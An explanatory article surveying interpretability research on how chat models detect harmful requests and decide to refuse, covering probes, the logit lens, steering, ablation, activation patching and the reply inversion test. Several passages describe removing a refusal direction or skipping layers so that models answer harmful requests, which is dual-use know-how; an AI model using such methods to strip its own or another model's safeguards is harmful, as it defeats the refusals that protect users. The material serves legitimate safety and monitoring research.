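# Whether harmful concepts are detected early and decided late inside transformers

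## What does it mean to detect harm early and decide late?

Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Several groups of interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have looked for the source of these refusals. They report that a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a reply) indicate early on that a request is harmful, and that a separate, later computation determines whether the model refuses. If this is right, the activations could mark a request as harmful while the model still answers it, or mark it as harmless while the model refuses. That possibility matters to anyone who edits a model, monitors it or trains it to be safe.

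### One request, step by step

Suppose a user sends a chat model the request "Write an email that tricks people into giving me their bank passwords." Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It surrounds them with a chat template, a fixed set of tokens that mark where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's reply should begin. The model then converts each token, including those in the template, into a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually several thousand.

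The model is a transformer, the network design behind today's chat models. It is a stack of layers, often 32 in a small model and 80 in a large one, and each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector, compares it with a "key" vector from that position and every earlier one, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the "value" vectors of those positions. The vector at "passwords" can therefore pick up information from "tricks". The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

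Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field's methods, write one layer as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, h′ₗ is the stream once attention has made its addition, and MLP is the feed-forward block. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The stream at any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This is why researchers can ask what a single component contributed, and why they can add or subtract a vector of their own and watch the result.

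After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For the password request, a safety-trained model puts most of the probability on the opening of a refusal. These openings can be very uniform. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, began 87 of 91 refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". The model picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the stack again for the next one until the reply is complete.

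### The hypothesis is three claims

"Detects early, decides late" bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately.

1. Harm is readable from the activations before anything has determined the refusal.
2. The model represents "this is harmful" differently from "refuse this".
3. A learned step connects the two, so that a detected concept leads to a particular kind of response.

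The idea that transformers detect harm early and decide late goes back to Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024). In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, they proposed that early layers recognise a harmful input, middle layers associate it with negative words, and late layers refine those into the first words of a refusal. They also argued that models learn to recognise harmful inputs during pretraining on ordinary text, and that safety training adds only the association with negative words.

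The third claim is easy to overlook because harm and refusal nearly always occur together in a well-behaved model. Political censorship separates them more clearly. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) reports on four models given politically sensitive questions in Chinese. A simple classifier could identify sensitive questions from each model's activations, with 94 to 99 per cent accuracy on kinds of question left out of its training. Yet the models replied very differently. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94 per cent of cases, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88 per cent. Something other than detection must explain this difference, and Frank calls this other factor routing.

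### Early and late in what?

Papers on this subject use "early" and "late" in three senses, often without saying which.

In one sense, "early" and "late" refer to depth in the network, so layer 5 comes before layer 25. Zhou and colleagues use the words this way, following the vector at the last position of the prompt up through the layers. Layer numbers are not directly comparable between models, since layer 16 is halfway up a 32-layer network but near the top of a 19-layer one.

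"Early" and "late" can also refer to position in the prompt. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last word of the request is the first position where an activation can reflect the whole request. The template tokens come after it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that activations at the last word group requests by harmfulness, whereas activations at the end of the template group them by whether the model goes on to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) calls a template token just before the reply the "decision site". Activations at the two positions can differ within a single layer, so this ordering does not imply that harm is detected in an earlier layer than the one where refusal is decided.

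The last sense of "early" and "late" is time during generation. A refusal can develop over many tokens, particularly in a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it replies. *HARC* (2026), a study of harmfulness and refusal signals in two small models, measures both signals in the prompt and at the tokens of the reply.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) shows why confusing these senses is a mistake. At layer 10 of Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages, Kompella and Mahajan added a vector that represents harm. In a single pass, this made refusal words more likely at layer 10, but the effect had vanished by the output. When they added the same vector at every token the model generated, it refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests that it had previously answered. Someone who looked only at depth would have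 concluded that the harm signal does not influence refusal. Kompella and Mahajan note that the result may not apply to models without a written train of thought.

### Tools that read

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A researcher records the residual stream h at some layer for many harmful and harmless requests, labels each request, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the sign of w·h + b matches the label. High accuracy on new requests means that harmfulness is decodable from that layer.

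A probe, which is a classifier trained on a model's activations, may be weaker evidence of early detection than its accuracy suggests. Each activation has thousands of numbers and the set of prompts is often small, so a probe can find a boundary for almost any labelling. Frank's probes for political content reached 100 per cent accuracy, but so did probes that he trained on shuffled labels. When tested on a whole category of question held back from training, the probes trained on real labels kept 91 to 100 per cent accuracy, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

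The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer to list the words the model would output if it stopped there. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used it on 17 refusals from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. "Sorry" was the top-ranked word in none of them at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 at the final layer. These counts show when the word appears, but the paper warns that they don't show when the model decides to refuse, because a middle layer may hold the same information in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot translate.

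The difference of averages is the simplest way to find a direction, meaning a vector along which some concept varies. For example, if activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, two positive film reviews might give (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two negative ones (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and dividing by that length gives the sentiment direction u = (0.6, 0.8).

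Now a new review arrives with activation h = (2, 1). Its projection on the direction, the amount of "sentiment" in it, is

h·u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

The positive average projects to 6.4 and the negative average to 1.4, so the midpoint is 3.9. The review's score of 2.0 is below the midpoint, so a probe with its threshold there would label the review negative.

Real models behave much like this. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used a few dozen adjectives to compute such directions in GPT-2 small, an early and tiny model. The difference of averages pointed in almost the same direction as the weights of a trained probe, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The projection also changed with context. In "Don't doubt it", "doubt" scored as negative at layer 1 and positive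 by layer 10.

### Tools that intervene

All of the evidence above is observational. To learn whether the model depends on a signal, researchers change the signal and see what happens to the output.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction u to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + αu. In the example, with α = 5, the new review's activation moves from (2, 1) to (5, 5) and its projection from 2.0 to 7.0. If the model now continues the text as though the review were favourable, the direction has causal influence on the output. A large push can also produce activations that never occur in ordinary use. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector may work through unintended pathways, so successful steering is evidence that the direction influences the output but doesn't explain how.

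Ablation takes something away. Removing one direction means subtracting the projection:

h − (h·u)u = (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The remainder has zero projection onto the sentiment direction. The steered activation (5, 5) leaves the same remainder, because the two vectors differed only in sentiment. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from a model that was classifying film reviews, the model lost 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy. Almost half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas alone. The model had collected the sentiment of a phrase at a token with no sentiment of its own, which makes it less surprising that template tokens matter for refusal.

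The most controlled method, usually called activation patching, is to swap activations between two prompts. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's output with the saved version, and checks whether the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are in English and are about a landmark's location, so any movement comes from the part of the model that distinguishes one landmark from the other. For refusal, the natural pair is a harmful request and a harmless one with nearly the same wording.

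Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone. Ablating one of them then changes nothing, so a test of necessity would miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that take over when others fail, making up about 70 per cent of the lost effect in one study. If ablating a component has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the component does not matter.

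### Why readable does not mean used

Activations contain a lot of information that doesn't affect a given output. For example, a probe could very likely identify the language of the password request, but the refusal may not depend on the language. A harm probe could also be responding to vocabulary that is common in harmful requests. Even if it detects harm itself, the later layers may use a different copy of that information.

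The sentiment study shows that a direction can be useful for reading a concept but much less effective for controlling the model's output. The difference-of-averages direction sorted the most extreme words in ordinary web text into positive and negative with 80 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues then swapped activations along a direction found the same way in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B. The swap flipped 82 per cent of the model's predictions on template sentences like those used to find the direction, but 17 per cent on real film reviews. Directions found by a method that optimises for causal effect flipped the predictions on about half of the real reviews. The readable direction was therefore part of the mechanism, but a fairly small part on realistic text.

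*SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that skip some of their layers to save computation, reports a comparable result for harm. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946, meaning a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95 per cent of the time. Yet in six cases skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and in one case running a layer that the model had skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. These seven cases don't establish how common such changes are, but they do show that a high probe score at layer 16 does not determine the reply.

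### What counts as a decision

If neither a probe nor the logit lens can show when a refusal is settled, then "decide" needs a definition based on interventions. The workable definition is that the decision point is the layer after which changing the detection signal no longer changes the response. "Decide" here does not imply deliberation. To find the decision point, a researcher steers or swaps the harm signal at one layer, lets the remaining layers run, records whether the model refuses, and repeats the procedure at the next layer up.

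Kompella and Mahajan ran a sweep of this kind on Sarvam-30B, steering harmful requests that the model had answered. Adding the harm vector at layer 8 produced refusals in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent at layer 10, 47 per cent at layer 12 and 29 per cent at layer 14. They conclude that the model commits at around layers 11 to 12. The refusal rate does fall most steeply around there, but the decline is gradual. Even at layer 14, the harm vector produced more refusals than a random vector of equal size, which had produced about 13 per cent in a related test.

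When steering stops working at some layer, the refusal may already be settled, or the added vector may be in a form that later layers do not respond to. The result can also depend on whether the test pushes the signal up or down. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson found that swapping harmful content in raised the refusal signal, while swapping it out had no consistent effect. Testing only the first swap would suggest that the decision was still open at that layer.

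The definition also applies to position and generation time, and a response can be decided in one sense while still open in another. Reblitz-Richardson got GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to refuse seven out of seven harmless requests by starting its train of thought with an analysis that made the request look bad. For those requests, the decision was still open at the end of the prompt, even if a probe might have clearly read harmlessness there.

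Deciding is also different from writing the refusal, which is the late computation that raises the probability of words like "sorry". Suppose the decision is settled by layer 12, so that changing the harm signal after that layer makes no difference. Layers 13 and up still have to produce the words, so damaging them could change the reply. In *SafeDepth*, skipping layers may have removed the link from harm to refusal, or it may only have disrupted the writing of a refusal that was already settled. To tell which, one would have to change the harm signal itself at the same depth.

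## How early can harmful content be read from a model's activations?

Zhou and colleagues based their claim of early detection on a probing experiment with five families of open models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, layer by layer, and trained two simple classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a flat boundary between two groups of points. The other was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

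Both classifiers did about as well as guessing on the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before any layer runs. Their accuracy approached 80 per cent after the first layer and passed 95 per cent a few layers later. The claim that models learn to recognise harm during pretraining is based on similar results from base models, which have had no safety training.

They published exact scores for a harder task with three classes: harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Guessing would score about 33 per cent. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the SVM scored 31 per cent on the embeddings, 85 per cent after the first layer and 99 per cent by layer 4 (of 32, counting from 0). Scores after the first layer were lower in other models. In Mistral-7B, the SVM scored only 39 per cent, but the small neural network scored 98 per cent on the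 same activations. How early harm becomes readable therefore depends partly on the classifier.

### What one layer can compute

The score on the embeddings had to be at chance. A chat template ends every prompt with the same tokens, so the embedding at the last position is the same for every request, and a classifier must give the same answer each time. Even a classifier that overfits badly would score this low, so the score does not show that the classifiers cannot overfit, though Zhou and colleagues cite it as proof.

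After one layer, attention has brought in information from the rest of the prompt, but only once. Leaving out rescaling, each head in the first layer adds this to the last position:

Σⱼ αⱼ V eⱼ

Here eⱼ is the embedding of the j-th token, V is the matrix the head applies to it, and αⱼ is the attention weight. These embeddings don't yet contain any information from neighbouring tokens, so the word "kill" contributes the same vector, apart from its weight, in "kill my neighbour" and in "kill a Python process". The feed-forward block that follows can respond to particular combinations of words, but its input is a blend that has lost most of the word order. A classifier that succeeds at this depth probably relies on vocabulary.

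Vocabulary is nearly enough to tell harmful prompts like these from harmless ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) sorted benchmark prompts with naive Bayes, an old method that uses no language model and scores a text by how typical its words and short phrases are of each class. Its accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 per cent and was above 95 per cent for most pairs of datasets.

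### Where the prompts came from

Zhou and colleagues took their harmful prompts from three safety benchmarks and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the harmless ones. The two groups therefore differ in authorship as well as harmfulness, and probably in topic, length and phrasing.

In an appendix to their paper, Zhou and colleagues trained the same classifiers to separate harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from harmless prompts written by Claude. Accuracy averaged 94 to 97 per cent across layers, although the topics were very similar. Claude's prompts were longer, at 14 tokens on average against 10, but the researchers could not tell whether the classifiers used length or something else. Because the classifiers can reach 95 per cent accuracy at identifying which model wrote a harmless prompt, the same accuracy at separating harmful from harmless prompts is hard to interpret.

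The confound also weakens the argument about pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the same style, so a base model's activations should reflect style whether or not they reflect harm. Zhou and colleagues also plotted the activations, without using the labels, with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay close. In most chat models, the harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups only after eight or nine layers. In base models, they never separated well. Perhaps safety training turns harm, or whatever goes with it in these prompts, from a minor feature of the activations into a major one.

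*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) has better evidence that pretraining matters. It compares models of about a billion parameters pretrained with and without toxic text. Probes on individual attention heads classified 8,960 statements that people had rated for toxicity. A language model had generated both the toxic and the harmless statements, so the probes could not separate them by authorship. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained on toxic text (p = 0.0002).

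### Separating anything from anything

A probe's accuracy can be meaningless even when the prompts are perfectly matched. A companion paper, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), describes the political probes that fitted even shuffled labels perfectly. Frank trained them on 24 questions about politically sensitive topics in China and 24 matched controls, and they scored 100 per cent in all nine models at every layer he tried. In Qwen3-8B, probes separating food from technology, science from history and geography from music also scored 100 per cent.

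Geometry explains this. A straight line can split three points on a page in any way one likes, provided they are not in a row. With four points it sometimes can't. In general, a flat boundary in d dimensions can split d + 1 points in every possible way, as long as they are not specially aligned. Frank had 48 points in about 4,096 dimensions. A probe that gives exactly the right label for every prompt has to satisfy 48 equations,

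w·hᵢ = yᵢ  for i = 1, …, 48

where hᵢ is the activation for prompt i and yᵢ is its label. The probe has 4,096 adjustable weights with which to do it. A solution exists for almost any set of labels, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts reveals nothing about what the model encodes.

This objection does not apply to Zhou and colleagues, who tested their classifiers on held-out prompts. But those prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so a classifier that relied on style would still score well.

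The more informative test used six topics: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and COVID. Frank trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not pass by memorising names. Mean accuracy at the best layer ranged from 93.8 to 100 per cent across eight models.

The test has weaknesses. The held-out categories are tiny, so a score of 88 per cent on Xinjiang can come from one error in eight questions. Frank also picked the best layer after seeing the results. When he averaged over layers between 40 and 75 per cent of the way through the model, the scores of six models changed by less than six points, but GLM-4-9B's score fell from 95 to 79 per cent and Phi-4-mini's from 99 to 83.

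The probes may have detected Chinese politics rather than political sensitivity, because all six topics concern China and the controls do not. A probe that detected only whether a prompt was about the Chinese government would still generalise from five topics to the sixth. Frank interprets the result as evidence of a general concept of political sensitivity. That may be right, but showing it would require controls about uncontroversial Chinese politics.

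He proposes that anyone who claims a model encodes a concept should state which of four levels the evidence reaches:

1. A probe separates the training examples. With few examples and many dimensions, this is automatic.
2. The probe works on a category it has never encountered, which suggests a general concept and not a list of topics.
3. Removing the probe's direction from the activations changes what the model does, so the direction has a causal role.
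4. The way the model fails after the removal shows what the direction contained.

When Frank removed the political direction from Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. In that model, the direction evidently carried knowledge of the topic as well as its sensitivity, which even a high probe score would not have shown.

By this standard, Zhou and colleagues' experiment falls between the first and second levels. It shows that their classifiers generalise to new prompts, but not to new kinds of harm.

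### Dangerous words in harmless requests

A probe that flags a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, is detecting dangerous vocabulary rather than harmful intent. XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that contain alarming words, has many such cases. Wang and colleagues found that probes for malicious requests wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of its safe requests.

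They also had GPT-4o write a harmless version of each benchmark prompt by replacing the dangerous part and keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had scored about 99 per cent on the original prompts, but they labelled 63 to 92 per cent of the harmless versions as malicious. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions from two of the benchmarks to remove the characteristic phrasing, and the probes labelled 83 to 100 per cent of these correctly. So the probes were responding to the benchmarks' phrasing as well as to individual words.

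Probes made the opposite error on new benchmarks, missing harmful prompts. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 99 per cent on data like its training data but recognised fewer than one in a hundred harmful prompts from two other benchmarks.

All these probes read the last layer, where the model has finished processing the prompt, so the failures can't be due to reading the activations too early.

Accuracy could collapse like this even if the activations encoded a stable notion of harm, contrary to what Wang and colleagues argue. A probe finds whatever boundary best separates its training prompts. If every harmful prompt comes from a safety benchmark and every harmless one from a general collection of instructions, the probe can rely on phrasing and ignore any signal for intent in the activations. The experiments do show that a probe trained this way is not evidence of such a signal, and Zhou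 and colleagues trained theirs in much the same way.

### Toxicity, layer by layer

Studies of toxic comments avoid some of these problems, because the toxic and harmless examples can come from the same source. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) trained a linear toxicity probe at each layer of five 32-layer base models. They used about 30,600 online comments, half of them toxic. With roughly six training comments per dimension, the geometry does not guarantee that a probe will succeed, unlike in Frank's first test.

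Accuracy stopped improving during a distinct phase of processing. This phase starts around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20 in four of the models, but runs from about layer 17 to layer 23 in OPT-6.7B. Cheng and colleagues identify the phase by its high intrinsic dimension, the number of independent quantities needed to describe how the activations vary in a small neighbourhood.

Other probes suggest what happens in that phase. A probe trained to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained was most accurate in the first few layers and much less accurate after them. Another, trained to detect sentences in which a random word had replaced a sensible one, as in "a sense of chalk and tranquility", was most accurate in the same phase as the toxicity probe. So individual words are easiest to read in the first few layers, while the toxicity of a whole comment takes several more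 layers to become fully readable. A probe on the first layers might still classify many comments correctly, since plenty of toxic comments contain obvious insults.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used paired sentences to reduce the influence of keywords, and found that the toxicity score rises most steeply late in the network, at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 14 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. This score is the size of an activation's projection on the toxicity direction, not the share of sentences that a probe classifies correctly, so it can grow because later layers amplify a signal that was already present. When they traced which internal features produced the scores for the concepts they studied, they found a shared core that appears early and persists through the network, which is compatible with early detection followed by late amplification.

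Palit and colleagues also tested whether the toxicity score and the next word depend on the same features. In Gemma, removing the features that fed only the toxicity score cut it from 103 to 41 and never changed the predicted word. Removing the features that fed only the prediction changed the word every time but barely changed the score. This result follows partly from how the features were selected, but it still illustrates how a model can register toxicity that its output does not show. They give the example of a neutral report that quotes an abusive message, which the model may continue with "removed".

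*GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) is harder to reconcile with very early detection. It compares what feed-forward blocks add for toxic and non-toxic text, and translates the difference into words. These are mainly context words in the first layers, and symbols and common function words in the last layers. Only the middle layers consistently produce toxic words. But the method translates activations into words, so it has the same limitation as the logit lens.

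The form of the signal seems to change with depth. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) trained toxicity probes at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compared their weights. Most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, with the lowest values in the early layers and higher values near the output. The model may re-encode the same concept across layers, or the early probes may detect vocabulary and the later ones meaning. The similarities alone can't distinguish these explanations, so toxicity probes that work at layers 3 and 20 may not be detecting the same thing.

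Classifiers have scored lower on hate speech than on harmful prompts, where scores are near perfect. *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (Masud, Khan et al., 2024) trained small classifiers on top of BERT, a language model from 2018, without changing BERT itself. Across seven datasets, most of them from social media, macro F1 ranged from about 0.63 to 0.89. This score penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. BERT's small size and age account for some of the gap, but ordinary posts are also much harder to classify than benchmark requests, where the two classes barely resemble each other.

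### Quotation, reclaimed slurs and veiled hate

A slur is easy to recognise, but a sentence that contains one may not be hateful. People quote slurs to report abuse, to discuss where the words come from, or to answer an abuser. Philosophers of language call this the distinction between using a word and mentioning it.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that language models often fail to distinguish making a harmful statement from mentioning one. For example, a sentence that calls a vaccine dangerous shares its key words with a sentence that criticises someone for saying so. These errors led the models to flag replies to hate speech and misinformation as hate speech or misinformation. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced the errors. This suggests that the models could partly recognise the distinction but did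 not reliably apply it, although the study tested outputs, not activations.

Members of a targeted group sometimes use a slur for themselves to express pride or solidarity. These reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because a post often doesn't show whether the writer identifies with the group. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) notes that whether a use is harmful sometimes depends on the speaker's social identity. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) likewise considers it essential to know whether the writer identifies with a community that has reclaimed the word.

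One prompt in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models judge such posts, tells the model to assume that the post's author belongs to the community in question, a fact missing from the post itself. The prompt also states that members of a group can use a slur against each other in a derogatory way, so identity alone does not determine whether a use is derogatory. Where the text leaves the author's identity open, no probe can recover it at any depth. At best, the activations could reflect a guess based on dialect or topic.

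Implicit hate poses the opposite problem, because it contains no slurs and relies instead on irony, euphemism and coded language. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes it as far harder to detect than explicit hate, partly because readers may need outside knowledge to understand it. To supply this knowledge, the paper uses a language model to write background information about a post.

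Some implicit hate should not need deep processing, though. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides implicit hate into shallow, targeted and context-dependent kinds. Once a coded meaning has become public knowledge, simple classifiers can detect it. A well-known code phrase works much like a slur, so it should be detectable in early layers, while a remark that is hateful only in reply to a particular event should be detectable only in later ones.

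*HatePrototypes* (2025) explores whether classifiers can stop at an early layer for both explicit and implicit hate. However, its models were fine-tuned on hate speech, which may make a distinction appear at an earlier layer than in an ordinary chat model. Successful early stopping in these models would therefore not show where the distinction normally appears.

### Early for words, later for context

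The most direct evidence on context comes from Frank's later work on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. He found that the signal for politically sensitive content forms at layers 15 to 16, a little under halfway up. At layer 16, the probe scored the same keyword differently in different framings, so it was not responding to the keyword alone. The comparison used an exploratory set of 17 prompts. It covered only layer 16, so framing may begin to affect the signal earlier.

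In the same model, Frank's probes classified questions from the held-out Tiananmen and COVID categories perfectly by layer 3. For Tibet, also held out, accuracy was only 63 per cent at layers 6 to 9 and levelled off at 88 per cent by layer 12. Frank suggests that some topics have more distinctive wording than others, which would explain why a few layers are enough for Tiananmen. Kompella and Mahajan also place harm detection in Sarvam-30B around the middle of the network.

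Slurs, alarming vocabulary, distinctive names and the stock phrasing of benchmark requests can be read from the first few layers. The figure of 95 per cent or more within a few layers is believable for this kind of harm. The toxicity of a whole sentence becomes fully readable later, mostly between a fifth and three-fifths of the way through the layers. Sensitivity that depends on framing is readable by about mid-depth, at least in Qwen3-8B.

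Intent matters most for refusal, but the evidence on it is the thinnest. A convincing test would be to train probes at every layer on similarly phrased pairs, such as "kill a process" and "kill a person", and then test them on whole kinds of harm left out of training. If the probes failed in the first layers and succeeded at layer 15, that would show where intent becomes detectable. High accuracy at layer 4 can't show this when the harmful and harmless prompts come from different sources.

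## Does the model represent "harmful" and "refuse" separately?

Research on this question grew out of the finding that a single direction in the residual stream controls much of a chat model's refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

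It was unclear whether the direction represented "this is harmful", "refuse this" or a mixture of both. Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful requests, then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal. A well-behaved model nearly always refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so sorting the prompts by refusal instead of harm would have given almost the same two groups.

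In one steered reply, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying "it can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The added vector may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have only triggered the opening of a refusal, after which the model supplied the kind of reason that usually follows.

### Prompts on which harm and refusal disagree

In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues sorted ordinary requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful but accepted, and harmless but refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. They chose these positions because they had noticed that chat models refuse fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing.

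The two groups on which the model behaved well served as reference points. Let R be the average activation for refused harmful requests and A the average for accepted harmless ones. Any other activation h then gets a score

s(h) = cos(h, R) − cos(h, A)

which is higher the closer h is to the refused harmful requests. The test is where the mismatched groups fall:

| Group | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
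|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

Activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request, but at the end of the template they group by whether the model goes on to refuse.

The template result is partly expected, because the model computes the first word of its reply from the vector at that position. By the last layer, the vector has to differ between requests the model is about to refuse and requests it is about to answer.

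The result at the end of the request is more informative, though style might explain part of it. If the accepted harmful prompts came from the same benchmarks as the refused ones, the two groups could cluster together because they are phrased similarly. Vocabulary is a less likely explanation, because models often refuse harmless requests for containing alarming words, and a signal that depended on such words would have grouped those requests with the harmful ones.

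Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens. The last token of the request was the only one whose activations grouped both mismatched sets by harmfulness in every model they tested. Researchers who read activations a token or two away could therefore miss the pattern.

### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues themselves raise another possible explanation for the clustering. The end of the template might also encode harmfulness, but wrongly for some requests. The model would then accept a harmful request because it had misclassified it as harmless, and the activations would form the same clusters.

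Ordinary steering can't rule out that a harmfulness direction actually represents refusal. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request and added it to harmless requests. The models refused them, just as they do when the refusal direction is added. We would expect this result whether the vector represents harm, which normally leads to refusal, or refusal itself.

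Their reply inversion test separates these possibilities by changing what the words of a refusal mean. After describing the request, the prompt asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Normally a harmful request leads to negative words and a harmless one to agreeable words. In this test it is the other way round. The examples in Zhao and colleagues' conference slides show the pattern:

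| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Add the refusal direction | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but in ordinary use the direction causes refusals. A change in how the model represents the request's harmfulness explains both effects. If the direction merely promoted refusal words, it would have reinforced "No", and it would not cause refusals if it merely promoted agreeable words.

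Adding the refusal direction to the bomb request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", even though "No" here meant that the request was harmless. If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely.

A reader of the LessWrong post about the paper objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, since a model that refuses declines to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that they named the direction for its function, which is to elicit whatever words express refusal in context. They expect that without the two prescribed answers, a steered model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

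The objection applies only to the refusal direction, which may have more to do with writing the refusal than with deciding to refuse. The test gives good evidence that this direction does not represent harm, but weaker evidence that it represents a decision.

If the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, a monitor could use that representation to detect harmful requests even when the model complies. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, called Latent Guard.

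### How different are the two directions?

According to Zhao and colleagues, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-2 is about 0.1. Two random vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of around 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions, as in the smallest Llama-2 model. A cosine of 0.1 is small, but still several times larger than expected by chance.

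A low cosine shows that two vectors point in different directions, but not that they represent different concepts. The refusal direction comes from a template token that is the same in every prompt, while the harmfulness direction comes from the last word of the request, which varies. A model could encode one concept along different directions at those two positions, much as toxicity probes on Llama-3.1-8B pointed in different directions at different layers.

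*HARC* derives a harm direction and a refusal direction from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then derives another pair from the first 32 tokens of the replies. For the reply's refusal direction, it compares refusals with harmful answers to the same kinds of request, so the harmfulness of the request can't explain the difference. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the harm directions from prompt and reply were similar, as were the two refusal directions, while harm and refusal directions from different positions were nearly perpendicular. This match across positions is evidence that position alone doesn't explain the low cosine between harm and refusal.

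The match was much weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B. At layer 27, the cosine between the prompt and reply directions was 0.31 for harm and 0.30 for refusal, while the reply's harm and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.69 with each other. In the reply, this model seems to have something closer to one shared direction than two separate ones.

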